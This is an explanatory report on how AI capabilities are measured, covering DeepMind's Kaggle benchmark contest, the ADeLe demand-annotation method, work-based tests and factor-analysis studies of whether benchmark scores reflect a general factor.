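In March 2026 DeepMind tried to fill some of the gaps with a public competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited entrants to design tests of executive functions and the four faculties with large gaps. The $200,000 prize fund offered $10,000 to each of the top two entries in each of the five tracks, and $25,000 to each of the four best entries overall.

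The results came out on 1 June. According to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the software tools site nocode.tech, the company Eros GenAI won one of the grand prizes for GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also repeats complaints that AI had written a different winning entry, but gives no evidence beyond the reaction on an internet forum.

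*Turn Bench* won a prize for executive functions, and one of its two designers described the work in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. He began with metacognition. The obvious method is to ask a model how confident it is, but the number it gives may have no connection with what it does next. He considered a betting game instead, in which the model can answer a question or decline, with money at stake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4 and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect

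p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. By answering, the model acts as though it is at least 80% sure. A computer can mark this test, so metacognition is not always expensive to score. The inference does assume that the model is trying to earn as many points as it can on average.

*Turn Bench* consists of simple games that change partway through. In one set, the player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. The goal then shifts, and the player may need a new plan. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but kept building to finish what it had started. The other games are battles in which the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which. All five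 human testers found the battles trivial, but some models struggled.

Tests like these take more computation to run than a list of questions. *Turn Bench* has eight variants with 100 scenarios each. At 20 turns per game, a full run would need 16,000 replies from each model, many of them several paragraphs long. The designer stopped games early once the outcome was clear, and Kaggle gave him a larger computing allowance.

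The preference for checkable answers also affected what entrants tested. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) tested planning with a shift-scheduling problem, because a computer can work out the best schedule. This is a sensible test of one kind of planning, but it can't show how well a system would plan a difficult conversation, which has no best answer to compute. The competition probably extended coverage most in the parts of each faculty that were easiest to mark.

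DeepMind has since repeated this approach. It launched Humanity's First Exam with a three-week contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

### Could tests of paid work replace them?

Someone who wants to know whether AI can do a job could reasonably test it on the job itself instead of on separate cognitive faculties. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do this with tasks from real professional work. A good result on these tests is direct evidence of usefulness, unlike a good result on a farm game. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, written by the designer of *Turn Bench*, acknowledges this limitation, noting that psychologists have decades of evidence linking human test scores to success at work but that there is little such evidence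 for language models.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index relied on human graders, which makes them hard to scale. Agents' Last Exam, from a group at Berkeley, uses code to score 1,490 tasks that experts contributed from 55 areas of digital work. AI Evaluation Digest reports that, as of June 2026, the best agents passed about a quarter of the tasks and almost none of the hardest ones.

A hospital deciding whether to let an agent handle its appointments would clearly get better evidence from a trial on appointments than from a cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues agree that cognitive tests should not replace testing the actual workflow. They see the two as complementary, with work tests informing deployment decisions and cognitive tests helping to explain failures.

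Work tests are a weaker basis for claims about general competence because they sample only existing jobs, and Agents' Last Exam samples only digital ones. An agent that passed every task might still be unable to learn a job that didn't exist when the experts wrote the test. A high score also wouldn't show how the agent would behave with an anxious customer, unless some tasks involved one.

It is less certain that cognitive tests can explain why agents fail at work. Most failures on Agents' Last Exam came from weak understanding of the subject area, not from botched execution, and researchers learned that from the work test itself. Existing benchmarks already test domain knowledge heavily, so this result gives little support to the idea that gaps in metacognition or attention hold agents back. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty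 affects performance on practical tasks.

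## How can one tell which abilities a benchmark demands?

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its items require. BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models much as reasoning tests did. A test suite can therefore seem to cover an ability that it doesn't test. To check, a rater can record how much of each ability each item requires, a method called demand annotation. Zhou and colleagues developed the most detailed version so far, ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

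### Rating an item

A demand level is how much of one ability an item requires, on a scale that doesn't depend on which systems take the test. For each of their 18 scales, Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example tasks per level. On the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, naming Abraham Lincoln's father is level 0, even though many people couldn't do it, because it requires knowledge, which has its own scales. Working out what "brolly" means from a sentence in which Alice opens one in the rain is level 2. Learning the board game Go by playing it, with experience of only chess-like games, is level 4.

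GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the battery's items. It received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The 16,108 items represent 63 tasks, and rating each item on 18 scales produced 289,944 ratings. About a third of the items come from a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in academic and professional subjects. Each item also has an unguessability score, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

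The Sally-Anne test from child psychology shows what a rating involves. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and while she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Zhou and colleagues suggest a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The other ratings in this table are illustrative, and another rater might rate some of them a level higher or lower.

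| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling other minds | 4 | The answer depends on Sally's false belief |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | One step leads from what Sally saw to what she believes |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 1 | The marble moves between two containers |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | The sentences are short and the words are common |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | There is nothing to count or calculate |
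| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | The story requires none |
| Atypicality | 0 | The test appears in many textbooks |

The item's unguessability is 50%, because there are only two places to look. Its low atypicality means a language model may simply remember the answer.

The 4 seems high for a puzzle that most five-year-olds can solve. It seems higher still by the yardstick that Zhou and colleagues describe for their levels. An item belongs at level l if a group of 10^l people would have a better than 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. If a share p of people can solve an item, the chance that at least one person in a group of N solves it is

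1 − (1 − p)^N

With 10,000 people, that chance reaches 95% when p is about 0.0003. Only about 3 people in 10,000 would therefore solve a true level-4 item, and far more than that can clearly solve Sally-Anne. In practice, the wording and examples in the rubrics seem to set the levels. The levels can still rank items within one scale, but many more people may reach a 4 for modelling other minds than a 4 for mathematics.

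### Do the raters agree?

Five people rated a sample of the items with the same rubrics. Zhou and colleagues used an index of agreement that is 1 when raters give identical ratings and close to 0 when the ratings vary as widely as random ones. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83 when they rated independently. They then reached a consensus by the Delphi method, in which raters see one another's answers and revise their own. Agreement with that consensus was 0.86 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3, another large model, and 0.74 for a much smaller Llama model.

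These are good averages, but some individual ratings were far apart. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the human panel gave 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o gave 4, perhaps because the people classed the topic as natural science and GPT-4o classed it as medicine. Whenever the two differed by at least two levels on an item's main demand, GPT-4o's rating was higher. Errors in that direction make a benchmark look more demanding than it is and exaggerate the ability of any system that passes the overrated items.

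### The demand profile of a benchmark

A benchmark's demand profile is a count of its items at each level of each scale, forming a coverage grid with 18 rows that is filled in from the items rather than the designers' description. Across the whole battery, most scales have plenty of items at the middle levels. The clearest gaps are again in spatial reasoning and modelling other minds, and fewer than 20 items require modelling other minds at level 5.

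The profile also shows how much of a large suite is repetition. Zhou and colleagues identified items whose ratings were nearly the same as those of their ten closest neighbours and deleted a random 90% of them. This removed about 62% of the battery, leaving 6,179 items, but hardly changed the ability estimates for any of the models they tested. Writing 50 hard social items would extend coverage more than adding another thousand exam questions.

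### From ratings to abilities

To measure one ability, researchers need items that are difficult mainly because they demand that ability. Few items require only one ability. Testing every combination of levels on 19 scales would take at least 6^19 items, or about 600 trillion. Zhou and colleagues simplify the task by counting an item toward a scale only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand on that scale.

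The Sally-Anne item therefore counts only toward modelling other minds, at level 4. An item with a 3 for logic, a 3 for quantitative reasoning and lower ratings elsewhere counts toward both. A medical question with a 2 for logic and a 5 for applied science is no use for measuring logic, because a system that gets it wrong may just lack the medical knowledge. The rule compares levels on different scales, so it would work best if a 4 were equally rare on all of them.

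The next step is to work out how often the system succeeds at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the system's ability. When d equals a, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. An ability of 4 therefore means the system gets about half of the level-4 items right, not that it has mastered level 4.

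This definition explains why an ability estimate can stay the same while the average score drops. Suppose a system with an ability of 4 takes two tests that differ only in the number of level-5 items:

| Demand level | Success rate | Items in test A | Items in test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 75% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 25% | 100 | 600 |
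| Average score | | 67% | 46% |
| Ability | | 4 | 4 |

The extra 500 items lower the average toward 25% but don't change the curve, because the fitting procedure gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 items.

The estimates are less reliable at levels with few items. Levels with fewer than 100 items get less weight, so adding items there can shift the curve a little. An ability estimate above 5 extrapolates beyond the rubric and depends partly on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20.

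The method has the advantage of scoring each system from its own answers alone, so releasing a new model doesn't change the scores of old ones. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, contrasts this with factor analysis, whose results can change depending on which models are sampled.

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, whose overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. All 15 models are now old, and the battery would probably not distinguish current models well, because it has few items at level 5 and o1's success rate there was already well above zero. The rubrics could accommodate levels 6 and 7, but this would require new items.

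### Do benchmarks match their designers' descriptions?

A benchmark can miss its stated purpose in two ways. Its items may cover only a narrow range of levels of the intended ability, which Zhou and colleagues call a lack of sensitivity. They may also require other abilities, which is a lack of specificity. For example, the items from a Chinese civil service examination are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on nearly every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so a model may get one wrong for reasons other than poor logical reasoning.

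The ADeLe Team gave 14 of the 20 benchmarks a validity percentage. It published the percentages and the scales involved, but not the formula. One rule fits all the figures:

validity = scales both claimed and measured / scales claimed, measured or both

The number of matching scales in this table follows from that rule.

| Benchmark | Scales claimed, measured or both | Scales both claimed and measured | Validity |
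|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Omni-Math | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Math (from LiveBench) | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Nine others | 2 to 6 | 0 | 0% |

This scoring method is harsh. A benchmark could measure both abilities its designers named and still get only 40% if its items also measured three others. Most useful tasks require several abilities at once. A chemistry problem, for example, usually also requires reading or arithmetic.

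The zeros are harder to interpret. The civil service exam is one of the nine benchmarks that scored zero, although its items clearly require logical reasoning. This is probably because a benchmark gets credit for an ability only if it has enough items across the range of levels, so a deliberately hard exam could get no credit because it has too few easy questions. Three of the other zeros went to MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA, which test reasoning about the order and timing of events. None of the 18 scales is about time, so the ADeLe Team had to describe these benchmarks in terms of quantitative and logical reasoning and everyday knowledge. Their zeros may be partly due to the lack of a scale for time.

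The profiles show that a benchmark's label often leaves out much of what its items require. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the check of 14 benchmarks as proof that current benchmarks do not measure what they claim to, but the check covered too few benchmarks and used too strict a rule to support such a broad claim.

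Designers often give readers little help in judging which abilities a benchmark demands. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, even when weak evidence counted.

Demand profiles are more informative than percentage scores when two tests with similar labels give conflicting results. One of the smaller DeepSeek reasoning models scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone who saw only one score could conclude that the model can reason, or that it can't. Zhou and colleagues found that the easy problems were mostly around level 3 for logic and quantitative reasoning, while more of the hard ones were at level 4. The model's ability is around those levels, where its curve is steepest, so a small rise in demand causes a large fall in its score.

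RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one version with numerical answers and one with written proofs. Its designers attribute the lower scores on proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. But according to the ratings, the proof version requires only slightly more reasoning, and notably more verbal expression, comprehension and metacognition. The two versions also use different grading methods. The lower scores are therefore poor evidence of a specific weakness in mathematics.

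### Predicting success on unseen tasks

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should predict which items a system will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models to estimate the model's chance of success on an item from that item's 19 numbers.

They judged the predictors mainly by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

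| Information about each item | New items from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The predictor that used the ratings reached an AUROC of 0.81 on unseen tasks, which is a good result. A Llama model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on unseen ones, at 0.79. The Llama model needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose performance it predicted, while the predictor that used the ratings trained in four seconds.

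A much simpler method, asking GPT-4o to rate an item's difficulty from 1 to 5, scores 0.70 on both unseen tasks and unseen benchmarks. The rubrics score about 0.11 higher on the tasks but only about 0.05 higher on the benchmarks. A good part of the predictive power also has little to do with thinking skills, since predictions based only on how unusual an item is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess score 0.64 on unseen benchmarks. The rubrics' drop from unseen tasks to unseen benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models, which are the closest of the 15 to the models people use today. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few very hard items and covers too few combinations of demands.

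Microsoft's blog post about the study, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not the percentage of correct predictions. It came from new items in familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

### What the ratings can miss

The first version of ADeLe covers only text, and Zhou and colleagues note that few of its benchmarks require a system to interact with anything. The rubrics are public, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites other researchers, on the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, to add scales and apply them to more benchmarks.

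A deeper problem is that the raters may share blind spots. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models under test, so it might have underrated the demands of items it couldn't solve. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation, on average, between its disagreements with the human panel and its wrong answers. However, the sample was small, and the correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38.

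Human raters can also overlook what makes an item hard for a model. GPT-4 failed puzzles like the one that asks for the missing letter in "do_r". A human rater would probably score this puzzle 0 or 1 on every scale, because people who can read find it trivial, and GPT-4o would probably give similar scores using the same rubrics. The agreement index would then be very high, and the predictor would predict success. The difficulty may actually come from the way language models receive text as tokens, which none of the scales covers. Agreement between raters shows that they understand the rubrics in the same way, but not that the rubrics list everything an item requires.

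### Matching AI systems to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to jobs. The team, which included several of ADeLe's developers, profiled six AI systems on benchmark items that a language model had rated. They used a new list of 18 capabilities in four families: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. The list includes working memory, which Zhou and colleagues had left out. The team chose abilities that almost all adults share but that employers can't take for granted in machines.

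Rating jobs in the same way as benchmark items would have been impractical, because few jobs come with written tasks for a model to rate and employees don't have time to rate everything they do. Prunty and colleagues instead asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability was to their work. They argue that workers are good judges of what their own work requires, though poor judges of what an AI system can do, and that job requirements change much more slowly than AI does. The employees' activities depended on a similar core of capabilities. The AI systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, so a buyer may learn more from a system's scores on each capability than from its brand.

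The employees' answers indicate how important each ability is to a job, but not what level of it the job demands. Prunty and colleagues compare an ability to an athlete's best high jump, so the demand level corresponds to the height of the bar. Knowing that height is enough to predict that someone whose best is two metres will fail at three.

Suppose a job's suitability score is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 for reading and 0.2 for social understanding. System A has abilities of 5 and 1, so it scores 4.2. System B has abilities of 4 and 4, so it scores 4.0. If the job includes calming angry customers, which requires level 3 social understanding, System A will usually fail at that part despite its higher score. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which systems to pilot, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to draw up a shortlist and still require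 a probationary period.

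## If benchmark scores rise together, are a few tests enough?

Testing every ability on a long list would take many thousands of new items, but most of that work might be unnecessary, because AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If this pattern is reliable, a developer could run a few good tests and predict the results of the rest. An empty cell in a coverage grid would then matter little, because the developer could estimate the missing score from the others.

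Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put this idea into practice in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They analysed the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks using factor analysis, which psychologists used to map human abilities, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They concluded that many of the tasks overlap and built a method for profiling a new model from a small subset of them. Unlike demand annotation, which starts from what each item requires, factor analysis uses only the scores.

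### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis begins with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. The analyst then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. For five benchmarks, these correlations form a five-by-five grid called the correlation matrix, with 1s along the diagonal because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself.

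Principal component analysis then replaces the benchmarks with an equal number of weighted sums, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. A component's eigenvalue is the variance it captures. Every benchmark starts with a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

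Two benchmarks are enough to see how this works. If they have a positive correlation of r, the eigenvalues are

1 + r and 1 − r

The first component is in effect the average of the two scores, and the second is the difference between them. When the correlation r is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. A model's average therefore contains nearly all the information in its two scores. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would account for half the variance.

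In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the method to 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.9% |
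| 4 | 0.05 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.6% |

The eigenvalues should add up to 5, but with rounding they come to 5.03. Krakauer summarises them with a single number, the effective dimensionality:

d = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

Five equal eigenvalues would give 25/5 = 5 dimensions, and a single nonzero eigenvalue of 5 would give 25/25 = 1. Krakauer's figures give 25/20.39, or about 1.23. The first component weights all five benchmarks almost equally, so it is very close to their plain average.

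Krakauer calls this component G, after g, the general factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. By this measure, the 19 models differ in fewer ways than people do.

### One factor or eight?

Larger samples of models also produce a strong general factor, as reported in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026). Other studies have found several factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) identified reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Maimon and colleagues found eight,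 including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor, 90% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor, 79% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor, 66% |
| Burnell and three colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
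| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |

The studies with more tests found more factors, perhaps partly because a narrow set of tests can reveal few distinct abilities. The *ADELE technical blog*, which explains the thinking behind demand annotation, treats the conflicting results as a sign that researchers have not met the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is a set of tests diverse enough to cover most relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

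The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component captures more variance than a single benchmark contributes. Parallel analysis is usually stricter, keeping a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would normally produce. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with six benchmarks and nine models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that component, but parallel analysis rejects it because random data can easily produce a second eigenvalue of up to 1.92. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and also required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance.

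They also assumed that their factors are uncorrelated. Zhu points out that this assumption spreads a strong general factor across several seemingly independent ones. Eight factors and one general factor can therefore both describe much the same data.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The best combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error in predicting held-out answers was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone and 0.22 for separate factors alone. These differences are small, and many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample contains less information than the same number of independent models would.

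### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI puts the idea of a general factor to practical use. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying method. They gave each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best fit an S-shaped curve like the one in demand annotation:

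score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Ho and colleagues fitted the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the two models would score about 17% and 93%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

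The single number summarizes benchmark scores well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in a measure outside the index, METR's measure of how long a software task AI agents can complete (on a logarithmic scale). The median for individual benchmarks was 62%. Epoch AI later found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the benchmarks in it, although this is partly circular because each benchmark contributes to the index. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so the index predicts scores on at least one of its benchmarks poorly.

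Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They found that some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the index's data. The first component explained about half the variance, and the second was only slightly larger than chance would produce. Models scored highly on the second component if they were good at operating computers and office tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

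This second component is weak evidence on its own because many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models. But the pattern fits Anthropic's well-known focus on agents and coding.

### Why do the scores rise together?

Whether a few tests are enough depends on why the scores correlate. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on very different tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

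In the deep world, an ability that nobody tests would improve along with the others, so a few tests would be enough to predict it. In the contingent world, the correlations would cover only the abilities that developers had worked on, so an untested ability could easily lag behind. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not automatically make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

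Psychologists have had a similar argument about g for more than a century. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that did not require any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent processes and every test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, which gives a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. If K tests all correlate at r, the first eigenvalue is

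1 + (K − 1)r

Ten such tests would have a first eigenvalue of 5.5, which accounts for 55% of the variance. That is well within the normal range for people, although nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to general intelligence. Other critics, including Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner, objected that a single factor hides distinct abilities. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern, which psychologists have found repeatedly, from the claim that a single capacity causes it.

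Language models' benchmark scores rise together partly because most models learn from much of the same internet text and developers study the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the general factor in models is better described as achievement than intelligence, because it resembles accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Time also inflates the correlations. If developers improved cooking advice and legal research through unrelated work, both would still be poor in a 2022 model and good in a 2026 one, so the two would correlate strongly across a sample covering those years. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar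 adjustment for model size on 19 reasoning tasks, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Release date and size explain part of the general factor, but a large part remains. Adjusting for them can't settle whether the general factor is deep or contingent, because a developer that spends more than another on every ability will have better models across the board, even compared with others released in the same month.

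### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that G rose while every company was scaling up similar models, then fell as they began to specialise. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
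| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The drop to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Changing one score could change the correlations substantially, and parallel analysis cannot be run on four models and four benchmarks. Scores near a benchmark's ceiling also leave little real variation to measure. The fall from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, using all five benchmarks, is better evidence, though each period has only seven models. In every period with enough data to run it, parallel analysis supported one factor and rejected a second.

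Krakauer also suggests that models trade one skill for another beneath the general factor (G), but arithmetic alone would produce roughly the correlations he found. After he removed G from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. G is almost the plain average of a model's scores, so removing it leaves how far each score is above or below that average, and these differences must nearly cancel out. If they cancelled exactly and had equal spread on all five benchmarks, the average correlation would have to be −1/4.

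The positive correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer interprets this pattern as a division between hard reasoning and routine execution, which seems plausible for these 19 models.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

A more direct way to find out whether a few tests are enough is to hide a benchmark's scores and try to predict them. Zhu did this with data as of 6 July 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models on the same tests. The main sample contained 96 model configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, tested professional work or tool use.

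The 12 benchmarks looked one-dimensional at first. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and the second eigenvalue of 0.91 was well below the 1.57 that random data could produce. Release date accounted for about half the variation in that factor. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

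For the prediction test, Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. One method used a model's average score on those 11, and the other used three factors that summarised those scores. Zhu fitted each method on four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until every configuration had been tested.

| Predictor | Variation explained | Mean squared error |
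|---|---|---|
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.225 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.187 |

The improvement of about 0.037 is small, but chance would not easily explain it (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). It barely changed when Zhu kept only one configuration per model. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did. These results are from ridge regression, a form of linear prediction. The average did better than the three factors with two methods based on decision trees, but those methods predicted the work benchmarks less accurately overall.

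Zhu attributes the apparent conflict to the two tests' different standards. Parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it is large, but even a small pattern can improve predictions. The 12 benchmarks therefore contain some information that a single number misses, even though they do not divide into clearly separate abilities.

This gives some support for running fewer tests. An average of existing benchmarks was enough to rank models roughly on a benchmark they had not been tested on, but it was less useful for choosing between similar models. The typical error was a little under half a standard deviation. If a benchmark's scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the prediction would typically be off by more than 9 points.

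Zhu's test was also easier than predicting an ability that no benchmark covers. When Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three could still help predict its scores. With a real gap, there would be no such closely related benchmarks to use. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

### Abilities that factor analysis cannot detect

Factor analysis works only on differences between test-takers, and only on the tests they took. This invented table shows why both limits matter. In it, a suite tests the first five abilities, and nobody has tested the sixth.

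| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Reading a simple sentence | Remembering last week's instructions | Calming an angry customer (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 45 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 55 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 65 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 75 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 85 | 100 | 0 | 30 |

The maths, coding and science scores are perfectly correlated. Every model can read a simple sentence and none can remember last week's instructions, so the scores in those two columns do not vary, and their correlations with the other columns cannot be calculated. An analyst would have to drop both. A single component would then explain 100% of the variance in the remaining three columns, which would look like perfect evidence of one general ability. Yet all five models have a serious memory problem, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on Hendrycks and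 colleagues' test.

Now suppose a fourth test measures how well the models calm angry customers. Its scores have zero correlation with scores on the other three, so the eigenvalues become 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the first component's share drops to 75%. No analysis of the original suite could have revealed this second dimension. A company that chose Model E for its complaints desk because the model had the highest average would have picked one of the two worst models for the job.

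Epoch AI suggests looking for such cases by giving models an unusual test that was not in their training data and checking whether the results follow the general factor. Developers rarely disclose everything they train on, so it is hard to know what counts as unusual. There is also a selection effect, because a test that the best models do badly on gets more attention than one that confirms the usual ranking.

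Haznitrama and colleagues tried something similar with three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and works out the rule to complete the grid. In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes known to be empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker matches cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, that changes without warning.

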